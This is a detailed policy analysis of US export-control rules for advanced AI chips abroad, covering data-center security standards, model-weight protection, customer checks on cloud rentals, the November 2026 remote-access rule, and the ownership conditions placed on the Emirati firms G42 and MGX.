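**Reports.** BIS asked for a "complete facility-specific chip accounting", but the item on installed chips in its reporting list, taken literally, covers only data centers in the top-tier countries, where the risk of diversion is presumably lowest. Another item covers the company's total computing power everywhere outside the embargoed countries, including chips it has received but not yet installed. The limit to top-tier countries is probably a drafting mistake, but a company that followed the exact wording could report a total for its middle-tier sites without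 listing what each one holds.

The supplement makes the company responsible for keeping its chips from being used to support censorship, unlawful surveillance and other human rights abuses. In some host states, the government is the most likely customer for such work. If the government also owns the operator, it's hard to see how the operator would refuse.

### Protecting model weights

Someone who copies a model's weights can run the model without paying to train it, and can remove its safeguards. The supplement's special rules applied to closed models (those whose developers have not published the weights) trained with at least 10^26 operations.

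One rule limits how fast data can leave. The operator must review every interface that gives access to the weights, determine the output rate its legitimate purpose requires, and block anything faster. If an interface is fast enough for a thief to extract the weights within six months, it must offer only a narrow set of functions, such as answering users' questions.

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and the operator stores each as one byte. The weights then take up 10^12 bytes, and six months is about 15.8 million seconds:

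10^12 bytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes per second

At about four bytes per token (a word or piece of a word), that is roughly 16,000 tokens per second. A busy data center could produce more text than that for its customers, so its main service would fall under the stricter rule. It should, because a thief who had broken into the servers could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking traffic. But the six-month test applies to each interface separately, so a thief using ten interfaces, each just below the limit, could steal the whole model in about 18 days.

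The rule on location matters more to host states. Under the supplement, a validated end user (VEU) could store the weights of the most powerful closed American models in a middle-tier country only at a facility owned or operated by a company from one of the 19 top-tier countries. An Emirati company that owned and ran a data center could therefore have become a national VEU and bought hundreds of thousands of chips, but could not have stored those weights there. To serve the models from its own territory, the host state would have had to let a company from a top-tier country own or run the site.

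VEUs also needed permission to train such models outside the top tier. They could fine-tune an existing one without permission if this took no more than 25 percent of the operations used in its original training. This limit rose with the number of operations in the original training. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, it was 2.5 × 10^26, which is more than the threshold at which a new model became controlled.

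None of these provisions applied to weights that a developer published intentionally. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule deleted ECCN 4E091, the control category on which the provisions depended. Without that category, the restrictions on weights in Supplement No. 10 would have nothing to apply to, even if the rest of the supplement had survived.

### Limits on where a universal VEU can build

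A universal VEU could not put its chips wherever it liked. BIS set three limits, all as shares of the TPP of the chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned:

- No more than 25 percent could be outside the top-tier countries.
- No more than 7 percent could be in any single country outside the top tier.
- If the company had its headquarters in the United States, no more than 50 percent could be outside the United States.

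An American company with the equivalent of a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have placed up to 250,000 in middle-tier countries, but no more than 70,000 in any one of them. It would therefore have needed at least four host countries to use the full allowance.

The limits kept most computing power in the United States and allied countries without restricting a company's total growth, and they prevented any single host government from seizing a large share of a company's chips. They were frustrating for hosts, because a middle-tier government could pass a model export-control law and guard the site with its army without changing the 7 percent limit.

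### Testing the standard against a state attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organization RAND, provides the best-known scale for the security of model weights. It defines five security levels (SLs) by the kind of attacker each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
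| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state service on a standard operation | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | One of the most capable states on a top-priority operation | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

Supplement No. 10 is probably close to SL3, with some features of higher levels. It includes several measures that Nevo and colleagues want developers to adopt soon, such as hardened interfaces and an insider-threat program. The building rules it borrows from intelligence facilities are stricter than those at most commercial data centers.

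The supplement falls short in several places against a determined state. For SL5, Nevo and colleagues recommend physical limits on bandwidth, special hardware that holds the weights and lets users only run the model, and completely isolated networks for more sensitive work. The supplement calls for rate limits but doesn't require them to be physical, and an attacker who controls the software that enforces a limit can raise it. It requires neither the special hardware nor the isolated networks. FedRAMP High, the core of the computer-security requirement, is a standard for unclassified data, and American agencies keep classified data on separate systems.

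Each new site that holds a model's weights adds some risk, even if it is as secure as the rest, because a thief needs only one copy and will look for the weakest site that has one. An operator could fairly object that leading AI developers have not reached SL5 either. When Anthropic introduced stronger protections for its models in May 2025, including limits on outgoing bandwidth, it aimed them mainly at non-state attackers and left out state programs that target the company specifically. It would be odd to demand more of a data center in Abu Dhabi than of the developer whose model it runs, but matching the developer's security would still leave the risk of an additional site.

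SL3 is easier to justify if the main worry is stolen chips. Resellers and smugglers are closer to criminal groups than to a thousand-person state operation, and guards, inventories and background checks work reasonably well against them. A host state that wants chips for hospitals and local-language models might sensibly accept this standard and keep the most dangerous model weights out of the country. The supplement's rule on where weights could be located was a rough version of that compromise.

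The host state's role becomes more awkward above SL3. Nevo and colleagues expect developers to need help from national security agencies to reach SL5. In the United States, those agencies answer to the same government that controls the chips. Abroad, the nearest agency with the right skills is the host's intelligence service, which could use its access to the site to copy the weights. The operator cannot remove this risk by hiring better guards, so the two governments would have to agree on who may enter, who watches them and what happens if the host service breaks the rules.

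### How G42 and Core42 have responded

The Emirati technology group G42 calls its controls on American chips a Regulated Technology Environment (RTE) and presents them as a compliance system built to satisfy US export rules. Its cloud company, Core42, runs data centers and has joined the public debate over whether such systems are good enough. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) attributes the view in its title to Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, who also set out to correct commentary he considered inaccurate.

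BIS has fewer chances to attach conditions when a company can import chips without a license, so that status could weaken security as easily as strengthen it. Al Kaissi's view is more convincing if the company fears losing the status. G42 and Core42 have large plans that depend on American chips, and one serious breach could cut off their whole supply, whereas a company that applies for each license separately might lose only one shipment.

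A company system like the RTE can cover doors, networks, staff access, logs and inventories, which make up much of what Supplement No. 10 requires. But outsiders have to take the system's quality largely on trust. Even the supplement's yearly certificate would have gone to BIS, not the public. A published summary by an independent assessor, including any failures, would be better evidence than G42's description or its critics' suspicions.

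### Missiles and drones

Supplement No. 10 requires defenses against physical and network intrusion, but data centers have also been attacked from the air. Amazon Web Services said in early March 2026, during the war with Iran, that drones had directly hit two of its data centers in the UAE and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged it. The company reported structural damage, disrupted power, and water damage from firefighting.

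Guards who arrive within 15 minutes can't stop a drone. An operator can spread its servers over several sites, store backup copies in another country and protect the power supply. The host state is responsible for air defense, and some states will need American help with it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report for the company Gladstone AI, estimates that one possible attack would cost about $20,000 and could disable a $2 billion data center for at least six months.

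A strike also makes chips harder to count. The supplement requires companies to account for chips lost to damage, but after a fire it may be difficult to tell which servers burned and which were stolen. American officials would want to examine the wreckage quickly, but the host's military might have closed the area. An agreement written before the war could have given them a right of entry.

The supplement's vetting rules also make military protection legally awkward. They require a VEU to be free of ties to "any" military end user, a term the EAR define broadly enough to include national armed forces, and they count "joint activities" as ties. BIS is unlikely to have meant to disqualify every American cloud company with a Pentagon contract, or to forbid a data center in Abu Dhabi from planning its air defense with the Emirati army. But a company that did such planning would want BIS to confirm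 in writing that it is allowed.

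## Checking who uses the computing power

Guards and inventories do not prevent remote access. A company in Shanghai can send its data and program to a well-protected data center abroad and download the trained model, and an inspector who counts the servers will find nothing missing.

Chinese companies already rent advanced chips abroad on a large scale. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, describes how the Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center, and how Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for the use of 15,000. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented chips in Southeast Asia. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief from the think tank IAPS, cites reports that Chinese companies could be renting the equivalent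 of 670,000 H100s, which would raise China's supply of advanced computing power by about 60 percent in 2026.

Until November 2026, such rentals were generally legal. BIS advised in January 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS could have restricted rentals through the conditions on its chip licenses, but Tan writes that it had not used this power.

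### The steps of a check

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks come from banking, where they are meant to stop money laundering. A data center in Dubai could run similar checks if a start-up registered there asked to rent 1,000 H100 chips for six months.

The operator first checks the customer's identity. It asks for the registration certificate, confirms that the person signing the contract is authorized to sign, and compares the names with American blacklists such as the Entity List. These checks stop little beyond blacklisted companies that use their own names.

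The operator must then trace the start-up's ownership until it reaches a company that no other company controls. The start-up belongs to a holding company in Singapore, which belongs to a company in Hong Kong, which belongs to a group in Shenzhen. If the operator stops at the holding company, it will see a customer from Singapore and miss that the ultimate parent is Chinese.

The operator also asks what the work is and checks whether the order fits. A company that says it runs a booking assistant for a few hotels has no obvious need for 1,000 H100s on the fastest internal network. Checking the answer later is more sensitive. Tan notes that cloud providers generally say they do not monitor their customers' work, partly for privacy, although they have the technical means. An operator can get some indication of the type of work without reading any data, because a large training run tends to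 keep all the chips busy for weeks, while the load from a public service varies with the time of day.

To calculate volume, the operator adds up the computing power it supplies to all companies with the same ultimate parent and converts the total to TPP. It has to repeat the whole check from time to time, because the start-up may change owners, double its order or begin renting its share to others. The contract should require the start-up to report such changes.

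The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already includes some of these steps in a license policy. Its January 2026 rule on chip sales to China requires applicants to list remote users who are located in any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran, or whose ultimate parent is located in one of them. Applicants must also explain how the receiving facility will limit rentals. BIS could ask a data center in a host state for the same list.

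### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS applied the new control to the chips rather than to the rental itself. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data center that supplies more than 12 million TPP to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. In practice, this mostly means China. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it.

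Under the US Export Administration Regulations, "knowledge" of a circumstance includes awareness that it is highly probable, and the Bureau of Industry and Security can infer that awareness when someone deliberately avoids the facts. A chip seller therefore can't protect itself by not asking who the data center's customers are.

If a data center takes on Chinese customers after its chips arrive, its owner or operator may need a license even though no chip has moved. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) adds that this applies even if the company holding the chips had no part in the original sale, such as a firm that bought its servers secondhand. Chips built into a foreign-made server are also covered, because BIS does not allow the EAR's usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of American content.

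As part of their due diligence, data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must look for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the embargoed countries or Macau. This is broader than the test for whether a license is required. If a company headquartered in Singapore has no parent company and a Chinese investor owns 20 percent of its shares, its rentals do not seem to require a license. The data center operator still has to find out about the investor, presumably to judge whether the company's headquarters is really in Singapore.

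BIS will review license applications case by case. This is more lenient than the presumption of denial it kept in January 2026 for Chinese-owned companies seeking to buy advanced chips outside China. A Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia might have a better chance of renting chips than of owning them. The difference makes some sense, since it is easier to cut off a customer who rents chips than to take back chips that have been sold.

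**Existing services.** A data center that was already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold has until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, 2026, to obtain a license. A pending application does not appear to be enough. A data center without a license by then faces "future export restrictions", which BIS does not specify in its summary. Tan says much of the computing power planned for Southeast Asia is under five- to seven-year contracts with Chinese customers. An operator that is denied a license may therefore have to break a contract that was legal when it signed.

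Morrison Foerster also warns that BIS makes "contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centers that served Chinese companies. Operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions have good reason to contest those assertions.

BIS does not require a license for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products for shoppers or videos for social media users, and says these do not pose the same threat to national security. But a customer can switch the same chips from ranking videos to training a language model, and ByteDance does both kinds of work. An operator that relies on the exception needs to keep checking how the chips are used, because a customer's statement at signing is weak evidence of what it will do a year later.

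The rule leaves one large gap. Selling chips to a data center in Virginia is not an export, so a Chinese company can apparently still rent them there without a license. Tan expected a rule covering only foreign data centers to push Chinese customers towards American ones.

### Working out the threshold

At 15,832 TPP each, up to 757 H100s stay under the threshold of 12 million. For Nvidia's newer GB300, at 60,000 TPP, the limit is exactly 200 chips. Nvidia sells these in racks of 72, so the third rack crosses the threshold. The table applies when the customer is a single company with a Chinese parent and the work is not a recommender system.

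| Rental | TPP | License needed? |
|---|---|---|
| 700 H100s at one site | 11.1 million | No |
| 1,000 H100s at one site | 15.8 million | Yes |
| 150 GB300s at one site | 9.0 million | No |
| 250 GB300s at one site | 15.0 million | Yes |
| 400 H100s at each of two separate sites | 6.3 million at each | No |
| 400 H100s at each of two linked sites | 12.7 million together | Yes |

Sites are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Large cloud companies routinely run their sites this way. An operator that moves customers between Johor and Jakarta when one site is busy would probably have to count the two sites together. Morrison Foerster suggests that such operators consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

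BIS is less clear about whether the threshold applies to each customer separately or to all of them combined. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s at the same site, each is below the threshold but together they are above it. BIS refers in one passage to computing power for "an entity" and in another to computing power for "companies". A cautious operator would count the two companies' chips together until BIS clarifies this.

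The threshold is low if the aim is only to prevent the training of the most advanced models. Running day and night at a third of their theoretical speed, 757 H100s would need more than six years to perform 10^26 operations. Tan similarly writes that INF Tech's 2,300 chips were enough to fine-tune a leading model but far too few to train a new one. Even if each chip counted as only one H100, INF Tech's rental would be three times the threshold.

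A low limit is easier to defend as a way to make evasion laborious. Chinese companies would need almost 900 unlinked data centers to rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100s in lots just below the limit. They might manage a few dozen, but they would struggle to train one large model across them because the chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly and very quickly.

### How checks fail

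| Method | How it works | What would give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Shell company | A new company with borrowed names on its papers fronts for the real customer | No staff or products; an address that hundreds of firms share; bills paid by someone else |
| Resale | An approved customer rents part of its share to others | More users than the customer has employees; work unrelated to its business |
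| Split orders | Several companies, or one company at several sites, each stay under the threshold | Orders for 700-odd H100s in the same month; the same engineers, software or bank account |
| Intermediary | A broker or smaller cloud company signs the contract and passes on the capacity | The intermediary won't name its customers, or names ones that can't be reached |

Some of these methods date from the first controls, in October 2022, when renting broke no rule. *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a Financial Times report that the Chinese company iFlytek rented Nvidia A100s through third parties after US controls barred it from buying them. It also mentions accusations that SenseTime, a facial recognition company, used intermediaries to buy components. The November rule covers both direct and indirect access, so using an intermediary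 is no defense now.

Payments and people are probably better clues to a hidden user than login records, because a cheap virtual private network can make a connection from Shenzhen appear to come from Singapore. A shell company with no income still needs someone to pay millions of dollars in rent and someone competent to run the training.

Splitting orders among different operators is the hardest method to catch. Each operator sees one legal order from one small customer, and its competitors will not share their records with it. Only an authority that receives records from all the operators could notice the pattern.

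Operators also have little incentive to check their customers carefully. An operator with a half-empty data center and a loan to repay loses its best tenant if it finds that the tenant has a Chinese parent company. Fear of losing its supply of American chips gives it a reason to check, but only if it thinks someone else might discover the tenant's ownership.

### Objections to the rule

Most of the objections predate the rule, because industry groups and some foreign governments had resisted controls on cloud computing for years. The most practical objection is the cost. In August 2026, Wang reported in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* that cloud providers and data centers in Southeast Asia could face heavier compliance requirements. Tan adds that the vetting would fall largely on the providers because BIS already struggles to enforce its controls on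 hardware.

The threshold reduces the burden of checking customers, because a provider can give a customer with eight H100s a quick check and save the full investigation for the few that rent hundreds. Uncertainty is a more serious problem, because an operator that misjudges whether two sites are linked, or who controls a holding company, could lose its access to chips. Morrison Foerster thinks companies should consider commenting on two issues, the threshold and the method of adding sites together, before the January deadline.

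Critics of the Framework's caps feared that restrictions would push buyers to Chinese hardware, and the same concern applies to customer checks. Nvidia similarly argues that broad access keeps foreign developers tied to American technology. The risk that buyers will switch lies mostly in later years and is greatest in Southeast Asia, where Tan expects the market for shared data center space to grow 42 percent faster than in the rest of the world.

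Some opponents say Washington would lose intelligence. US law allows the government to collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad, so a Chinese company that rents from one may reveal what it is working on. But Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer data centers in third countries because American agencies can see less there. If so, a rule that makes those data centers harder to use would deprive the agencies of little intelligence, and might send some customers to places where the agencies can see more.

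One argument for waiting is that the United States could keep the restriction in reserve as a threat, while using it early gives China another reason to build its own chips and to retaliate. Tan calls it a lever that Washington can pull only once. That seems too strong, because BIS issues licenses case by case and can grant them more or less freely as relations change. Retaliation is a more serious concern. In 2025 China, which makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, answered an expansion of US export controls with sweeping restrictions on rare earths. Its Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after the new rule appeared (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026).

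### Earlier attempts

In January 2024 BIS proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. Providers would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, identify the real owners of corporate customers, and ensure their foreign resellers did the same. They would also have had to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. BIS appears never to have finalized the proposal, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that called for the AI reporting requirement.

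BIS tried a narrower approach in the AI Diffusion Framework by adding a "red flag", or warning sign, to its guidance for exporters. BIS warned providers that helping a company from outside the top tier train one of the most powerful closed models carried a "substantial risk" of aiding an illegal export of the model's weights, according to the text reproduced in ETO AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*. The warning lost its purpose when BIS deleted the control category for model weights.

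The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would let BIS regulate remote access directly, including access to chips inside the United States. A first version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. Representative Michael Lawler introduced another in April 2025, and the House passed it on January 12, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to congress.wiki's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), and was still there in the summer. It will lapse if it has not passed by January 3, 2027, when the present Congress ends.

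The House and Senate texts differ on KYC checks, and the Senate version covers only customers who rent the raw machines. IAPS points out that a customer could avoid the checks by training the same model on a managed platform, where the provider runs the machines and the customer supplies the data and settings. It recommends covering these platforms too.

The House version seems to cover finished software used over the internet, and so perhaps chatbots. The Commerce Department has already told Anthropic in a letter that the company needed a license to export two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals, and IAPS finds it unclear whether using a model online would count as an export.

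If the Act passes, American providers will need to verify customers and keep records of individual transactions, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (Wise, 2026). American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* warns that the bill would probably also limit innovation in the United States. The Act would remove an inconsistency for host states, whose data centers must now turn away customers that an American competitor may accept.

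### What the host state would have to change

An operator can set up most of a know-your-customer (KYC) check through its contract with the customer, including the right to count the chips the customer uses. The host state's law matters more when the operator wants to verify the customer's answers or pass them on to a foreign government.

**Company registers.** Singapore has required most companies to record who controls them since 2017, but the public can't search the central register. In 2022 the European Union's highest court struck down on privacy grounds a rule that had opened such registers to everyone. A host state could instead give data center operators a limited right to search its register, which would normally take legislation. The operator would see only the links in the ownership chain that are on that register, so it would miss the decisive link in the Dubai example, which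 is in Hong Kong.

**Bank secrecy.** A data center operator can see which account a customer pays from, but not who put the money there. The bank may know, but in many countries the law forbids it to say. For a routine check, the operator can ask the customer for financial statements or a bank reference. For an investigation, the host state needs a law that lets banks or financial regulators share records with the officials who enforce export controls.

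The names of owners and engineers are personal data. Under EU data protection law, an order from a foreign authority does not by itself justify handing them over; the transfer needs a legal ground, such as an international agreement. A data center in Portugal might therefore need its government's help to comply fully with a request for customer files from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Laws on the secrecy of communications could also stop an operator from inspecting what its customers run, though counting chips and measuring electricity should raise fewer problems.

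A host state could require every operator to tell one agency about each rental above, say, 100 H100s, including who owns the customer and where the payment comes from. Officials could then add up orders that look harmless separately. Contracts can't achieve this, because no operator has the right to see its competitors' customers. This is probably the most useful law for a government willing to pass only one on the subject, though it would miss orders split between countries unless those countries' agencies compared lists.

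## Setting conditions on ownership and control

A supplier state has reason to ask who owns a data center, even if the site's guards and customer checks are good. Customers may change every month, but the owner usually stays for years and appoints the managers who decide which customers to accept. The owner can also replace the head of security or sell the site. If the owner is a Chinese company, Beijing can press it to do any of these things.

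Ownership also affects whom the supplier state can punish. American courts can easily reach an American parent company, but if a company's shareholders, directors and assets are all in Abu Dhabi, the United States can punish it mainly by cutting off chip sales.

### Six tests of control

| Test | What officials ask | How a company could pass without a real change of control |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Where is the head office? | Rent an office abroad and keep making decisions at home |
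| Ultimate parent | Which company is at the top of the ownership chain? | Cut the largest shareholder's stake to 49 percent |
| Foreign stake | What share do foreigners own? | Replace foreign shares with foreign loans that carry vetoes |
| Board seats | Who appoints the directors? | Reserve the important decisions for a shareholder |
| Equipment suppliers | Who made and maintains the hardware? | Remove the equipment for the inspection and bring it back later |
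| Right to operate | Who runs the servers and admits customers? | Hire an approved operator but keep the right to dismiss it |

BIS mostly uses the first two tests to decide whether a company counts as Chinese for chip sales, and whether a buyer in Malaysia or Brazil counts as American and so does not need a license. Both tests have yes-or-no answers, which makes it easier for a seller to screen many orders. But a Chinese investor with 49 percent of a Malaysian data center company may still control it if the other shareholders each hold small stakes.

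The remaining tests come closer to measuring actual control, though a company can satisfy them on paper too. G42 held a minority stake in the American chipmaker Cerebras when Cerebras first filed to go public in 2024. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, investigated the stake because of G42's ties to Chinese technology companies. According to the business publication EnterpriseAM, the committee cleared the stake after Cerebras converted it into non-voting shares that gave G42 no influence on the board. But G42 accounted for 85 percent of Cerebras's revenue in 2024, which gave Cerebras a strong reason to heed its wishes whatever kind of shares it held.

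### G42's break with China

The United States has applied nearly all of these tests to G42. The company's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. G42 built its infrastructure with Chinese partners such as Huawei and had close business ties to the genetics company BGI, according to Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan report on the Trump family's dealings with the UAE.

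The most serious allegation is that G42 passed technology to Huawei that later improved two Chinese missiles, the PL-15 and PL-17. It comes from a 2022 US intelligence assessment, which the Financial Times revealed in October 2025. Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) notes that G42 called the allegation "false and defamatory" and that the Biden administration had considered putting the company on the Entity List. Outsiders cannot judge the allegation without seeing the evidence.

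G42 then removed its Huawei hardware and moved work onto Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that Microsoft said the deal was backed by a binding agreement with the US and UAE governments, the first of its kind. Microsoft also gained the right to audit how G42 used the technology. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* records that the Biden administration supported the partnership.

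This assurance agreement made Microsoft, a private company, responsible for checking G42's compliance. Microsoft has the technical skill to do this and could lose its own standing with BIS if it overlooked a serious breach. But it has also invested in G42 and profits when G42 grows, which gives it a reason not to report problems. The public knows the agreement mainly from Microsoft's description, so it is hard to say what the US or UAE government could do if G42 broke it.

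G42 also gave up its Chinese investments. In 2024, a fund that held them went to Lunate, another investment firm in Abu Dhabi. Senate Banking Democrats cite reporting that describes the transfer as an attempt to hide the ties. Any forced sale needs a buyer, so the choice of a local one proves little by itself. The more important question is whether the people who run G42 still have a say over the fund, which a review of G42's own accounts alone would not show. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary at the State Department, told Congress in February 2026 that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had cut its Chinese ties.

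American officials still hesitated to let G42 own chips. After G42 was reportedly left out of an early deal to supply a few companies in the UAE, its spokesperson said the company could safely house and own the most advanced chips, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). A month later, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s.

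### What it means to "become U.S. companies"

The July 2026 rule that upgraded the UAE let G42 and Core42 receive advanced chips without a license for 270 days, until April 6, 2027. BIS says in the Federal Register that if the two companies "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply to keep their approval. The Commerce Secretary would have 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser.

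The phrase about becoming American appears only in BIS's explanation. Under the regulation itself, the approval expires automatically unless BIS gives notice otherwise. G42 would therefore be wise to get a notice from BIS before April, even if it became American in every sense.

Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that the rule does not define "become US companies". It could mean at least three things:

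- **Incorporation in the United States.** This is quick and says almost nothing about control. Senate Banking Democrats describe how a company associated with Sheikh Tahnoon appeared in Delaware about a week after a meeting in the UAE.
- **An American headquarters.** The same rule approves a list of "U.S.-headquartered" companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, so this reading fits the text best. G42 could move its head office without selling a share.
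- **A majority of American owners.** Emirati officials have reportedly promised that US investors will own most of G42, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*.

Core42 already does substantial business in America. In June 2026 it announced that it had expanded its New York site from 18 to 60 megawatts, and it also has facilities in Dallas, California and Minnesota, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's Core42 more than triples US data centre capacity to 60MW* (2026). American courts could seize assets at these sites, which is one of the benefits of American ownership, but the sites don't make Core42 an American company under any of the three readings.

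The rule lets UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, receive the same chips without a license, a deadline or an American owner. This exemption does not cover state-owned corporations or government contractors. Still, it shows that Emirati control cannot be the whole reason for the condition. American officials may be worried about G42's history in particular, or they may want American investors to share in its profits. G42 would have a better idea of what to change if BIS said which reason applies.

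The deadline is also a weak threat because the rule, like the validated end user program, has no provision for taking back delivered chips. G42 therefore has a strong incentive to order early. Its supply of electricity and finished buildings may limit those orders more than the rule does.

### Talks with American investors

Within days of the rule, the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). On September 4, Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to TNW. The options included bringing in an American majority shareholder and setting up a new company in the United States. G42 had made no final decision and would not comment.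 These September reports are the latest public account of the talks.

G42 already has two large American investors, Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, alongside Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund. A majority owner would be much more exposed than these investors, because it would depend on the UAE for land, power and permits, and its data centers would be within range of Iranian missiles. It would also have to agree with Sheikh Tahnoon on how much influence he would keep. That is a lot to negotiate by April, so G42 seems more likely to keep its chips, at least for a while, through a new application to BIS.

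One observer quoted in Fortune's *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (2026) thinks Humain, G42's Saudi counterpart, is bringing in outside investors partly to prepare for a similar arrangement with Washington.

### MGX and the Trump family's business

BIS treated a third Emirati company, MGX, differently. MGX is an investment firm backed by Mubadala and G42, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's MGX part of $40B Aligned Data Centers acquisition* (2025). In the July rule, BIS said it intends to "favorably review" license applications involving MGX for chips and servers bound for the UAE. Morgan Lewis notes that this statement of intent is not in the regulatory text and that such shipments still need a license.

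G42 therefore needs no license for now but has a deadline to meet, while MGX needs licenses but has no deadline and does not have to become American. BIS keeps more control over MGX in one respect, because it can attach security conditions to each of MGX's licenses. But BIS has promised a favorable review, which makes it harder to insist on tough conditions. If Sheikh Tahnoon's influence were the reason for G42's ownership condition, the same condition should apply to MGX, which Senate Banking Democrats say he owns and controls.

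The promise to MGX quickly became politically controversial. MGX had used USD1, a digital currency issued by the Trump family-affiliated company World Liberty Financial, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called the rule "corrupt" and demanded that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick testify, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC article reposted by ChinaTechNews.com.

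Warren also pointed to Sheikh Tahnoon's purchase of 49 percent of World Liberty. Senate Banking Democrats say he bought the stake for half a billion dollars four days before Trump's inauguration, and that at least $187 million reportedly went to Trump family entities up front. G42's chief executive and general counsel later joined World Liberty's board.

The Commerce Department said it upgraded the UAE because the country is a Major Defense Partner and had supported the United States in the war against Iran. The CNBC article includes no direct reply to Warren from the administration or MGX. According to the article, the rule contains no evidence that the family's business influenced it. MGX had declined to comment for Newsio's *The Abu Dhabi investor that's funding AI while trying to save TikTok* (2025), which quoted an earlier attack by Warren on the firm.

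Helberg had answered a similar charge at the February hearing. He said it wrongly assumed that the UAE could not otherwise have obtained the technology, since the United States wants to export AI chips. That explains why Washington would sell chips to the UAE, but not why it would single out particular companies there. But the order of events does not prove a bribe, because the war gave the administration another reason to reward the UAE.

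A demand for American ownership could create further conflicts of this kind. Somebody would have to buy a majority stake in G42, and without a published definition the administration would in effect decide which buyers qualify. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether it chose them for their security record or their political connections.

### American ownership and the host's control

Just Security expects American ownership to give the US government greater oversight of G42's operations. This is plausible because Congress can summon an American parent company's managers and courts can demand its records. But how much oversight increases depends on who actually controls the parent company.

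Suppose an American investment fund buys 51 percent of an Emirati data center company, and Emirati investors supply 90 percent of the fund's money. The Emirati side then has the following economic interest in the company:

49% + (90% × 51%) = 94.9%

The fund's American managers are still free to vote the shares as they like, but if they hope to raise another fund from the same investors, they have a strong reason to follow those investors' wishes. A rule based on shareholdings would treat this company as American, while a rule based on who can dismiss the operator or overrule its decisions about a customer might not.

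An American majority stake would make G42's access to chips politically safer, since the US government is usually reluctant to hurt American shareholders, but BIS could still end that access by changing its list of approved companies. TNW therefore overstates what G42 would gain when it calls ownership the only structure that needs no renewal and says it turns a license into a property right.

A host state that accepts majority American ownership gives up control over its own infrastructure. The American owners could refuse to expand a site in Abu Dhabi, prioritize customers elsewhere, or shut down a service if the US government asked. The UAE has been promising other governments this kind of control through "digital embassies", which keep their data under their own laws wherever the servers are. An Emirati official told Trends MENA that every government should have "full sovereign control".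 Core42 runs the technical side of this service. If it came under American control, US courts could more easily order it to hand over data stored abroad, which would make the UAE's promise less convincing.

One compromise would be for the host to own the land, buildings and power plant while an American company owned and ran the servers. The US government would have an operator it could punish, and the host could refuse to renew the company's lease. But the host would own very little of the computing power, and owning computing power was probably why it wanted its own data center.

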